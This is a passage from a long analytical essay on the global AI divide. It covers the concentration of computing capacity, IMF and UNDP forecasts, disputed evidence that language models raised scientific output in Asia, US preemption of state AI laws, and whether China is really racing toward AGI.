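The gap is widest in building AI. The United States received about 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity between 2022 and June 2026, China 10 per cent and all other countries 18 per cent. Newsroom America's *TIME Essay Warns AI Race Leaves Most of the World Behind* (2026) reports that Vashistha (2026) uses these Epoch AI estimates in *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race* to argue that billions of people have little say over the technology. Countries other than the United States and China produce about 58 per cent of world output and the United States about 25 per cent, so the United States added roughly nine times as much AI computing capacity per dollar of output as those countries. Researchers are a little less concentrated in the United States and China than computing capacity is. Of more than 10,000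 people who published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2025, three quarters worked for American or Chinese employers.

The poorest countries barely appear in figures on AI development. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners* cites the World Bank's finding that high-income countries, with 17 per cent of the world's people, account for 87 per cent of notable AI models and 91 per cent of venture capital funding. They also have 77 per cent of the capacity in data centres that rent out space, while low-income countries have less than 0.1 per cent.

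Microsoft estimates that 16.3 per cent of people in the countries it studied used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1 per cent in the first half. The United States ranked twenty-fourth, while the United Arab Emirates and Singapore were among the leaders, although neither develops the strongest models. Both had invested heavily in fast internet and in teaching people digital skills.

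Richer countries still use AI more than poorer ones, partly because more of their people are online. According to the Center for Global Development's *Three Reasons Why AI May Widen Global Inequality*, only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries had internet access in about 2024, compared with 93 per cent in high-income ones, and a fixed broadband connection in low-income countries cost 31 per cent of an average monthly income. Governments can fix a shortage of connections with old technology, unlike a shortage of advanced chips.

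User counts also don't measure how much people do with AI. Someone who asks for a recipe once counts the same as a chemist who runs AI agents all day. Even in rich countries, much business use is shallow. When the European Central Bank surveyed more than 5,000 firms in late 2025, 27 per cent were not using AI and only 7 per cent used it significantly. The firms most often blamed a lack of AI skills. A country could therefore catch up in the share of people who use AI while falling behind in how much it benefits from their use.

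### Two forecasts of divergence

*The Next Great Divergence* (2025), a report from the United Nations Development Programme, argues that many countries are slow to adopt AI but already exposed to the disruption it causes, and that this combination could reverse decades of catching up by poorer countries. The title refers to the "Great Divergence" of the nineteenth century, when industrial countries pulled away from the rest.

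UNDP's argument assumes that AI is a general-purpose technology on the scale of the steam engine, that countries' unequal starting points determine who gains from it, and that governments do too little to change the outcome. The evidence for unequal starting points is strong, at least in Asia and the Pacific, the region UNDP studied. About a quarter of the region's people are offline, and fewer than one in five rural residents can do a simple calculation in a spreadsheet, according to UNDP's 2026 summary of the report. Because of the third assumption, UNDP's warning is a conditional forecast that countries will diverge if nobody intervenes.

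UNDP estimates in *AI risks sparking a new era of divergence* (2025) that AI could add around 2 percentage points to the region's annual growth. If that lasted ten years, the region's output would be about a fifth larger than without AI.

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects much less. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, put AI into the IMF's model of the world economy. They started with an assumed rise in productivity in a benchmark country and scaled it for each region:

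gain = benchmark gain × (preparedness × exposure) / (benchmark preparedness × benchmark exposure) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could affect more than it affects the median job. Preparedness is an index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation, on which the United States scores 0.77 and low-income countries 0.35. Access is whether a region can get the chips, data and models it needs, and the main forecast uses a value of 1 for every region. Because economists disagree about how much AI will raise productivity, the IMF team ran a high case, in which AI adds 4.3 per cent to American productivity over ten years, and a low case, in which it adds 1.5 per cent.

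| Region | Extra output after ten years, high case | Low case |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia and elsewhere | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| Low-income countries | 2.7% | 0.9% |

Every country gains, but the relative gap widens slightly. In the high case, a low-income country's output falls by 2.6 per cent relative to America's. If the country would otherwise have grown one percentage point a year faster than America, AI would set back its catching up by less than three years over a decade.

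The poorest countries would do worse without trade. By the formula, their productivity gains are only 18 to 39 per cent as large as America's, depending on the industry, but their output gains are half as large. This is probably because in the model they trade with richer countries that AI has made more productive.

Cerutti and colleagues then halved the gain from AI in low-income countries and in emerging economies other than China, to represent restrictions on chips and technology. In that run, America's gain was more than three times that of the low-income countries. In another run, raising poorer countries' preparedness to the level of the best in their group narrowed the differences but did not remove them.

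These forecasts may understate the divergence because the model treats the productivity gain as a fixed input. Countries in the model cannot use better AI to invent still better AI, the feedback that produced the extreme results in Sytsma's simulations. The model also leaves out unemployment and foreign ownership of companies, so it cannot represent profits flowing from a Brazilian subsidiary to its American parent. Leicht's "permanent periphery" depends heavily on where such profits go.

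The Center for Global Development warns that automation could also threaten poor countries' exports, a risk the formula leaves out. These countries have often grown by exporting clothes or, more recently, services such as call centres. In the formula, a call centre's exposure to AI raises its productivity. But if foreign customers can replace the call centre with software, the Philippines could lose an export industry. The Center cites an estimate that automation could eliminate 60 per cent of jobs in Bangladesh's garment sector by 2030, though much of that loss would come from robots and sewing machines rather than language models.

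The agreement between these three organisations is weaker evidence than it looks, because the Center's article is part of a UNDP project and all three use the IMF's preparedness index. If that index poorly predicts who benefits from AI, all three are wrong for the same reason.

### More papers from Asia

The best-known evidence for a narrowing gap concerns scientific papers. Most leading journals publish in English, so a physicist in Seoul has to write up results in a foreign language. Language models make this writing easier, and the researchers who find it hardest should benefit most.

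*Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 2.1 million papers posted between January 2018 and June 2024 to arXiv (physics, mathematics and computing), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social science and law). The team had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, then built a detector of AI-written text from the differences in vocabulary between the originals and the rewrites. They dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract the detector flagged, and compared the author's output before and after that date with the output of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

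Output rose by 36 per cent on arXiv, 53 per cent on bioRxiv and 60 per cent on SSRN. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions had the largest increases, ranging from 43 per cent on arXiv to 89 per cent on bioRxiv. Increases for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries ranged from 24 per cent on arXiv to 46 per cent on SSRN.

Suppose the first group had been writing 50 papers and the second group 100. With the arXiv gains, they would write 71.5 and 124. The gap would grow from 50 to 52.5 papers, but the first group's output would rise from 50 to 58 per cent of the second's.

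Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, found a flaw in how the study dates adoption. Imagine an author who writes one paper a month on average and never changes pace, and a detector that flags 20 per cent of papers at random. The month before the first flag cannot contain a flagged paper, which makes it more likely to be a month with few papers. On average it has 0.8. Later months have the usual 1, so output seems to jump by 25 per cent although nothing happened. In general, if the detector flags a share *p* of papers, the false gain is

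1 / (1 − *p*) − 1

Renault and colleagues then repeated the analysis on real papers with meaningless flags. Flagging every abstract that contained an ordinary word such as "data" or "paper" produced about the same rise as the AI detector did.

Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, that the flaw is real, but argue that it explains only part of the rise. To avoid the problem, they identified AI users from papers written in 2023 and compared the same people's output in early 2022 and early 2024. Output rose by 17 to 25 per cent, depending on how strict the detector was. That comparison has no control group, so the rise includes the effects of anything else that changed between those years. A more cautious test with a control group gives a rise of about 7 per cent. Kusumegi and colleagues now defend the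 direction of the association but not its size, and have never claimed to show that AI caused the rise.

The reply does not repeat the comparison between regions, which matters most for convergence. The flaw alone could create a regional difference, because the false gain grows with the share of papers flagged. If the detector flagged 20 per cent of papers in one group and 10 per cent in another, the false gains would be 25 and 11 per cent. Non-native English speakers are among the most active users of AI writing tools, according to *Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (2025), so the detector probably flags more of their papers. Some of the larger gain in Asia may be real, but nobody knows how much.

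Even the original result partly reflects language rather than country. Among authors with Asian names, those at institutions in Asia gained significantly more than those in America, Britain, Canada and Australia in only one of the three archives. "Asia" also includes China, Japan and South Korea, which were already strong in science, so we can learn little from the results about countries such as Malawi or Bolivia.

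Other studies of language and publishing have mixed findings. *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) found that papers written with AI more often had first authors from places where English is not the main language, but left open whether AI makes science more equal, because access to the best tools varies. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) cites a study by Kwon and Yang in which growth in computer science publications did not close the gap in output between native and non-native English speakers.

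### More papers is not more knowledge

When a scientist writes up an experiment in a week instead of a month, the time saved adds to knowledge only if it goes into more research or lets the scientist publish a result that would otherwise have gone unreported.

Kusumegi and colleagues found signs that some of the extra papers are weak. Papers in more complex prose were more likely to get into a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they were written without AI, but less likely if they were written with it. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference. Good prose is no longer the rough sign of careful work it used to be. Editors who cannot rely on it may pay more attention to where an author works, which would hurt unknown researchers at little-known universities, whom easier writing was supposed to help.

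Broader data show less change than people hoped or feared. In *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the full text of 2.5 million papers in five fields from 2015 to 2025. Most trends in vocabulary, range of topics, structure and collaboration continued after 2022. The number of papers in computer science and physics grew faster, and the researchers associate this with language models. The number of mathematics papers from Asia also grew quickly, but it had been doing so since 2015. In health and life sciences, a jump in Asian output in 2023 was probably a recovery from the pandemic.

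These measures track how scientists write, and they stop before the wave of AI proofs in 2026. Language models that polish English are cheap and available almost everywhere, but the models that resolved the most famous problems belonged to a few American companies. AI may therefore be narrowing the gap in publications while widening the gap in discoveries.

### Two poles in AI research

Countries can also learn to build AI by working with those that already do. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) counts how many papers each pair of countries wrote together and how often each country cited the other, using about 2 million AI papers published from 1990 to 2021.

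Raw counts mostly show which countries are big. In 2021 Italy wrote 198 papers with France and Tunisia wrote only 52, but those were 15 per cent of Tunisia's international papers and 5 per cent of Italy's. To correct for size, the researchers generated 500 random networks for each year. On average, each country kept its real number of partners and joint papers, but chance decided who worked with whom. They then calculated

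*z* = (actual papers − average in the random networks) / standard deviation in the random networks

and treated a tie as significant if *z* averaged more than 2 over the five years from 2017. The citation network got the same treatment.

China had significant ties with 17 countries, mostly neighbours and old partners such as Pakistan, while the United States had significant ties with 46. China and the United States wrote more papers together than any other pair of countries, but fewer than expected for their size, and the shortfall has grown since 2000.

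Among the 30 most productive countries, Britain and Germany moved towards the United States and away from China. France, Italy, the Netherlands, Canada, Japan and Israel moved towards both. A large group, including Brazil and Russia, moved towards China without clearly moving towards the United States. Five countries in that group (India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan) also moved away from the United States.

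Gallo and colleagues summarise this as developing countries, along with some developed ones, integrating only with China. The data support a narrower claim. The list of the 30 most productive countries leaves out nearly all poor ones, and the group moving towards China includes Australia and Spain, which another of the paper's measures shows moving towards both China and the United States. The groups also reflect how collaboration is changing, not how close it is. India, for example, has moved away from the United States but still works with it significantly more than chance would predict. The papers predate ChatGPT, the recent export controls and DeepSeek's R1.

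The study weakens the case that the world is splitting neatly into two camps. A country that works with both poles can learn from both, and if one cuts it off, it still has the other. For a follower, that may be worth more than a slightly closer relationship with the leader.

### Rent, download, build or supply

A country without a frontier developer has four main ways to respond, and most will combine them.

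Renting American models is the easiest option, gives access to the best models, and is what most people do. In August 2025 American models received 93 per cent of visits to the websites of major American and Chinese language models, according to a RAND study of 135 countries cited by the Council on Foreign Relations. DeepSeek had raised China's share to 13 per cent within two months of releasing R1, but that share then fell to about 6 per cent. These figures don't count the use of Chinese models that people download and run locally. Renting requires little money at the start, but a foreign government can end it suddenly, as the June export order showed.

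Downloading an open-weight model avoids that risk. Munga (2026), in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*, explains that African developers choose models based on cost, availability, and how much control they give. Munga thinks Washington is so focused on reaching the frontier first that it is neglecting the contest over whose models people use. Local developers can adapt an open model to Swahili or to a country's medical guidelines, but they still need chips to run it and foreign companies willing to publish newer versions.

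For many uses, a small model is enough. UNDP suggests offline tools that help health workers decide which patients need urgent care, and tools that advise farmers through basic mobile phones. These narrow the gap in AI use where the need is greatest. They do little to narrow the gap in research, since a farmer who gets better advice on pests is using knowledge that someone else produced.

Most countries cannot afford to build a frontier model. Britain, one of the larger markets, attracted $4.5 billion in private AI investment in 2024, about a ninth of what Anthropic was spending on compute each year by autumn 2026. Countries could share the cost. UNDP proposes a common cloud for AI research in Southeast Asia and a joint South Asian effort to build models in local languages. The countries involved would have to agree on where to put the computers and who uses them first.

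Countries that lack frontier models can also supply something that frontier developers cannot do without. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan's TSMC makes most of those chips. Japan produces roughly 90 per cent of two kinds of chemical that chipmakers need. Saudi Arabia and the Emirates offer land, energy and money for data centres. Such countries can earn a great deal from AI and have something to bargain with if another government threatens to cut off their access to models.

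That position took the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan decades to reach, so it is little help to a country starting now. Customers also try to reduce their dependence on such suppliers. American incentives helped persuade TSMC to commit $165 billion to factories in Arizona, although the United States is expected to have only about 28 per cent of leading-edge chipmaking by 2032. The Gulf states faced another danger in 2026, when the war with Iran disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, including shipments of the Qatari helium that chipmakers use.

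Competition between suppliers helps the countries that buy from them. *Beyond the U.S.-China Binary* (Dhanani, 2026) describes how China, India and the Gulf states are giving the Global South new choices in building AI. For the buyers, this is ordinary competition for customers, even if the sellers call it something else.

### Is self-sufficiency worth the price?

The case for a country building its own AI is strongest where losing access to foreign models would do the most harm. A government that runs its hospitals, tax system or army on a foreign model gives another government a way to hurt it. Companies that build models also train people who go on to start other companies, and they decide which languages a model handles well and what it refuses to discuss. Partly for similar reasons, France has decided to replace some of the Microsoft products and other American platforms its government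 uses.

One argument against building a national model is that the money could instead go to electricity, schools or broadband, which the IMF's formula suggests would raise the gain from any model, foreign or domestic. Leicht warns that a weak national model would also handicap the firms that had to use it. Because prices fall so quickly, a model that was expensive to train may soon be competing with a better one that costs almost nothing to download.

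Complete self-sufficiency is also impossible, even for the leaders. The United States depends on Taiwan for chips and on China for rare earths, and China cannot yet make enough advanced chips. A small country that trained its own model on imported Nvidia processors would replace dependence on one American company with dependence on another. The new dependence would be less urgent, though, because chips already delivered keep working after a government stops new sales.

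Most countries would therefore do better to make sure they can run AI than to try to invent it. A government could rent the best models for everyday work and keep enough chips and engineers at home to run an open-weight model in essential services if the rented one became unavailable. This would cost far less than training a frontier model and would protect against a shutdown like the one in June. It would not close the gap in building AI, and it would help close the gap in research only if the country also had scientists and the laboratories to test their ideas.

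UNDP cites One Laptop per Child, a programme that gave computers to schoolchildren in poor countries, as a warning about such plans. Many of the laptops went unused because the schools lacked trained teachers, suitable lessons and reliable internet.

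## The race argument in American lawmaking, and the evidence on China's aims

The belief that AI is a race also affects lawmaking in the United States. In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives proposed to stop states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years. Congress had passed no general law on AI, but lawmakers in 45 states had considered nearly 600 bills to regulate it that year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states' AI regulations* (2025). Supporters of the ban argued that so many rules would slow American companies down while China kept developing AI.

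### How the argument ran

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, made the race argument at a hearing on 8 May 2025, recorded in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025). He said that the country leading in AI would shape this century's world order, that China aimed to lead by 2030, and that America had to choose between its tradition of free enterprise and European regulation. His model was Congress's deliberately light regulation of the early internet, including a 1998 moratorium on internet taxes meant to stop state laws from holding back online trade. He added that the American and European economies were about the same size in 1993 and that America's is now more than 50 per cent larger.

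These precedents are weaker than they sound. The tax moratorium originally ran for three years, not ten as Cruz told the hearing, though Congress later extended it. A ban on taxes is much narrower than a ban on safety rules. Cruz credited part of America's faster growth to shale oil and gas, and he gave no estimate of how much state AI laws would slow anyone down.

Companies and their lobbyists made the same argument. According to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*, Incompas, a trade body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, lobbied for the ban, and its chief executive called the ban important "in the race against China". The policy researchers Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer, quoted in IAPP's *House Commerce Committee floats 10-year moratorium on state-level AI enforcement*, warned that state bills could undermine American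 innovation just as competition with China was intensifying. Broadband Breakfast reports that President Trump later wrote that without a single federal standard China "will easily catch us in the AI race".

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had a different complaint at Cruz's hearing, that he could hardly imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. That is a reason for one set of rules, which could be strict, but the moratorium would have removed the state rules without replacing them with federal ones.

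Many Democrats also believed in the race but opposed the moratorium. Senator Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, told the same hearing, "I am all for winning", by which she meant public money for chips and research, more electricity and common technical standards. Less than eight weeks later, she helped defeat the moratorium.

### From the Senate vote to the end of 2026

The House committee approved the ban by 30 votes to 24, along party lines, and the House passed it on 22 May as part of Trump's tax and spending bill. Senators then softened it. One version would have denied certain federal subsidies to states that regulated AI (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). A final compromise would have cut the ban to five years and exempted some laws that protect children and musicians.

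Most Republican governors opposed the moratorium, as did parents whose children had died after being harmed online. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, negotiated the compromise with Cruz and then abandoned it. She argued that Congress should not block state protections until it has passed its own laws on children's safety and privacy, according to her statement in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment by Blackburn and Cantwell to remove the moratorium. Cruz also voted for it, after listing China among those who "hated the moratorium".

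The idea was less unpopular than the margin suggests, since the compromise had seemed likely to survive only hours earlier. Blackburn objected to leaving people unprotected and the governors objected to losing their powers, so the vote was not a judgment on the race argument.

Three weeks later the Trump administration published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with the heading "Winning the Race". Its introduction describes "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI and compares it to the space race. It argues that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The plan tells federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when they award AI-related money, and to limit funding where those rules might make the money less effective. But it evidently does not treat all oversight as a handicap, since it also promises not to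 interfere with "prudent" state laws and calls for government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

The administration and its allies kept trying to override state laws.

| Date | Attempt | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Clause in the annual defence bill | Republican leaders left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but cannot repeal state laws |
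| March 2026 | White House framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard | Recommendations to Congress only |
| June 2026 | House draft with a three-year ban | Sponsors introduced a narrower bill in July |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission statement that some state AI laws conflict with federal rules | Proposal only |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act | Not passed; a sponsor proposed to protect stronger state laws |

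A coalition of technology companies, backed by the White House's AI chief, pushed for the clause in the defence bill, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Like the moratorium, the clause offered no federal rules in exchange, according to Axios' *What Trump could do next on state AI laws* (2025).

On 11 December, Trump acted alone and issued an executive order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It starts from the claim that leadership in AI will promote American security and "dominance across many domains". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the order created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws. States with "onerous" AI laws could also lose their share of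 leftover federal broadband money, which the states together expected to total about $21 billion. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, replied that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws.

Pressure can change a law without overriding it. In May 2026 Colorado replaced its AI Act, one of the broadest in the country, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change, although nothing on the public record proves it. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

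Politics in Washington had also started to change. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates the shift to April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. Until then, he writes, officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and focused on overriding state safety laws. By June the same administration was using export controls to withdraw Anthropic's newest models, which showed that it was willing to slow down an American company when it saw a danger itself.

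Two House members, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft that month that combined federal oversight with a three-year override of state laws (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). Bullock called it the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, but thought it would do more harm than good because its override was so sweeping. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the core of the draft as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The act would require large developers to publish transparency reports and submit to independent audits (the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). As introduced, it would stop states from adding duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports.

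In November Trahan proposed a federal floor instead, which would override weaker state laws and leave stricter ones in place. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, according to *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (Klaassen, Klonick and Smith, 2026). The race argument has thus persuaded the executive branch far more than it has persuaded Congress.

### Does deregulation win a race?

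In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, the law professor Abiri (2025) accepts for the sake of argument that countries are competing, and asks whether dropping safety rules would make any of them more secure. Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that it would. This belief rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that rules slow innovation a lot, and that the lead does more for national security than the rules would have done.

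Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months as evidence against a lasting American lead. Such percentages are hard to interpret, and Epoch AI reports that Chinese models lag by seven months on average, which suggests that the American lead is short but persistent. It is still odd to give up ten years of state regulation to protect such a short lead.

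Abiri's evidence on the cost of regulation comes mostly from other industries. Car makers survived environmental standards, and a 2017 review of research on environmental regulation found that its effects on competitiveness were generally small. Environmental rules for cars may be a poor guide to regulating AI. But the White House's own plan gives Abiri some support, because it lists distrust and a lack of clear governance and risk standards among the reasons for slow AI adoption.

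The size of the slowdown matters a great deal. Suppose rules slow American progress by a share *r*, while Chinese companies keep moving at the old American pace. A lead of *L* months then shrinks by 12*r* months a year and disappears after

*L* / (12*r*) years

A 5 per cent slowdown would take almost twelve years to use up a seven-month American lead, a 20 per cent slowdown about three years, and a 50 per cent slowdown 14 months. So the argument against regulation could justify opposing a rule that halves the speed of research without justifying opposition to one that requires an annual audit. This calculation probably overstates the danger, since followers who learn from American models would slow down too. It would understate the danger if AI began to speed up AI research, because each lost month would then mean more lost progress.

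Abiri's answer on security is that deregulation makes cyber attacks and mass disinformation easier in the near term, later lets models help small groups make biological weapons, and eventually encourages countries to deploy systems they cannot control. Because AI spreads quickly, each country also faces the dangerous abilities its rivals have released without safeguards. The paper's title therefore adapts the Cold War phrase "mutually assured destruction".

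This part of the argument applies only to dangers that domestic rules can reduce. A California law could make an American company test its model more carefully, but it could not stop a criminal from downloading a Chinese open-weight model that builds exploits. That limit is a reason to add international rules while keeping domestic ones.

Arbel and Tokson object mainly to how the word "race" affects ordinary policymaking. Governments weigh benefits against costs for drugs, power stations and cars, even though these industries face foreign competition too. Once AI is treated as a race, they argue, speed outranks everything else. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. Arbel and Tokson add that a lasting military victory would require America to conquer China, destroy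 its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation, and that politicians who want this should say so.

They also expect that, without a race policy, companies would spend more time on testing, if only to avoid being sued. This is their weakest premise, because American AI companies were competing fiercely with each other before anyone published an action plan, and they would still compete for customers if China stopped developing AI.

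### Who benefits from the story

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have cited competition with China when seeking government funding and looser rules. In 2017 Altman told American intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that it was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, facing senators after a scandal over Facebook users' data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's 2025 comments on the action plan mention China more than 30 times in support of its requests, which include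 looser copyright rules for training data.

In August 2025 Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman launched Leading the Future, a political fund that raised more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the AI industry and oppose policies that might help China.

The race story is therefore useful to the people who tell it, which is a reason to check it but not evidence that it is false. The companies also use it to support opposite policies. Anthropic cites China to argue for tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says America wins by sharing its technology worldwide. If the story can justify both policies, it isn't enough to decide between them.

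Critics also have funders. Transformer discloses that its main funder, the foundation Coefficient Giving, also paid for work at RAND and Georgetown's CSET, two research organisations that helped to shape President Biden's chip controls. Many people outside the industry also accept that AI development is a race. The Hill reported in July 2025 that outside observers generally thought the administration was not overstating the race or the importance of winning it, though one of the people it quoted worked for an investment firm.

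### What Chinese documents and companies say

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at Cambridge, argues in his 2025 paper *The Most Dangerous Fiction* that America and China are not in a race towards a decisive strategic advantage, and that believing in such a race is dangerous because the belief could cause one. In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence. He also co-authored the research behind Transformer's article, so that article and his own work are not independent sources.

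Chinese policy documents mostly support him. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation AI Development Plan, which set the goal of leading the world in AI by 2030 and described AI as a new focus of international competition. But the plan measured success largely by economic targets, such as a core AI industry worth more than a trillion yuan. It came out five years before ChatGPT and did not describe a rush to build one all-powerful system.

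China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 focuses on the use of AI, aiming for intelligent devices and AI agents to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. It lists scientific research first, ahead of industry and public services, so the Chinese government does want AI to produce knowledge. Transformer finds no reference in the policy to AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. The Chinese term can also mean "general-purpose AI", which suggests a widely used technology much more than a superhuman mind. China's main economic planning agency has itself compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet.

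The Chinese government's actions are consistent with what it has said. It has not pooled the country's scarce AI chips in one national project, and it turned down Nvidia's faster H200 chips when it could have had them.

Chinese leaders nevertheless use the language of rivalry. Abiri quotes President Xi Jinping telling officials in 2018 to occupy "the high ground" in core AI technologies. In 2025 Xi called AI a strategic technology and urged officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In the Communist Party's newspaper, the computer scientist Gao Wen has called AI a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers. China also loosened its rules for generative AI in 2023, dropping a plan to license every service in advance. Abiri regards this loosening as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice.

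But China's final 2023 rules still require companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and respect "core socialist values". Anyone who argues that America cannot regulate because China will not wait has to account for these rules.

Abiri and Ó hÉigeartaigh both reject the race argument but describe China differently, mostly because they use "race" to mean different things. Xi clearly wants China to be strong in AI and less dependent on America, but he could want this without planning to reach superintelligence first.

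The introduction to the White House's 2025 plan does not mention superintelligence either. It covers new materials, drugs and energy, and whose technology will set the standard. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". David Sacks, another adviser, has defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Ó hÉigeartaigh's evidence therefore counts heavily against Leopold Aschenbrenner, and against the Biden officials who feared that China would reach AGI first, but much less against the 2025 plan, because China is clearly competing for users and to set standards.

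### The strongest evidence on the other side

The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said openly that their companies are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI). In a speech in September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as only a starting point and superintelligence as the ultimate goal. Transformer argues that Chinese investment is a fraction of American investment, and compares the roughly $2 billion Zhipu has raised with the $13 billion Microsoft has put into OpenAI. The general point is right, but Zhipu is a small company, and Alibaba's three-year plan for AI, at over $53 billion, is four times Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

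Transformer also mentions prominent Chinese scientists, such as Zhu Songchun, who doubt that bigger language models will lead to general AI and think it needs a body that can act in the physical world. They disagree with Silicon Valley more about how to reach general AI than about whether to pursue it.

The lack of a Chinese state project to build superintelligence is also weak evidence that China is not racing, since America has no such project either. In America, private companies are competing to build it while the government removes obstacles for them. If that counts as an American race to superintelligence, Alibaba's programme is at least some evidence of a Chinese one.

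China's military plans are the other main piece of contrary evidence. The 2017 plan includes a section on moving AI between civilian and military uses, including command decisions and weapons. China's 2019 defence white paper says that war is becoming more dependent on information technology and that "intelligent warfare" is on the horizon. *Harnessed Lightning*, a 2021 study by CSET, used published contracts to estimate that the Chinese armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. Such spending gives other armies a reason to respond, which is enough for a security dilemma. But buying drones, target recognition and command software to improve an army does not show that anyone is trying to build a superintelligence.

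China could also have a secret programme that its published papers don't mention. Abiri concedes that evidence about Beijing's intentions is circumstantial, because officials debate in private. But a secret effort to overtake the American companies would need an enormous number of chips, which China is short of, so it would be hard to supply and hard to hide. A change of policy seems a more realistic danger. The latest five-year plan appeared a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and months before AI resolved the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis. Chinese leaders may since have concluded that frontier AI matters more than they thought.

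American rhetoric could encourage them. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai for an AI conference when the White House published its plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line about global dominance made life very hard for people in China who argue for safety guardrails. This is one person's remark, but it describes the effect Ó hÉigeartaigh fears.

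The public evidence so far fits a picture in which China wants to be strong in AI, use it widely and stop depending on the United States, while some Chinese companies have much larger ambitions. Whether the United States should race if the Chinese government adopts those ambitions is a separate question.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have twice before raced against a rival that turned out to be far behind. Physicists urged the American government to work on an atomic bomb because they feared that Germany would build one first. The fear was reasonable, since German chemists had discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. But in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time for the war, and German research stayed small.

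The Allies did not learn this until November 1944, when an American intelligence mission captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific head, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon, as he relates in his book *Alsos* (1947). The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project that December because its original purpose had gone, but almost everyone else stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945. The United States tested its first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

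By then there were other reasons to continue the project. America was still at war with Japan, some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union, and the government had spent about $2 billion. Companies also have other reasons to develop AI, mainly profit, so proof that China was not racing would remove one argument for speed without making them slow down. The bomb also started the race that had not existed before. Stalin greatly expanded the Soviet programme after Hiroshima, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

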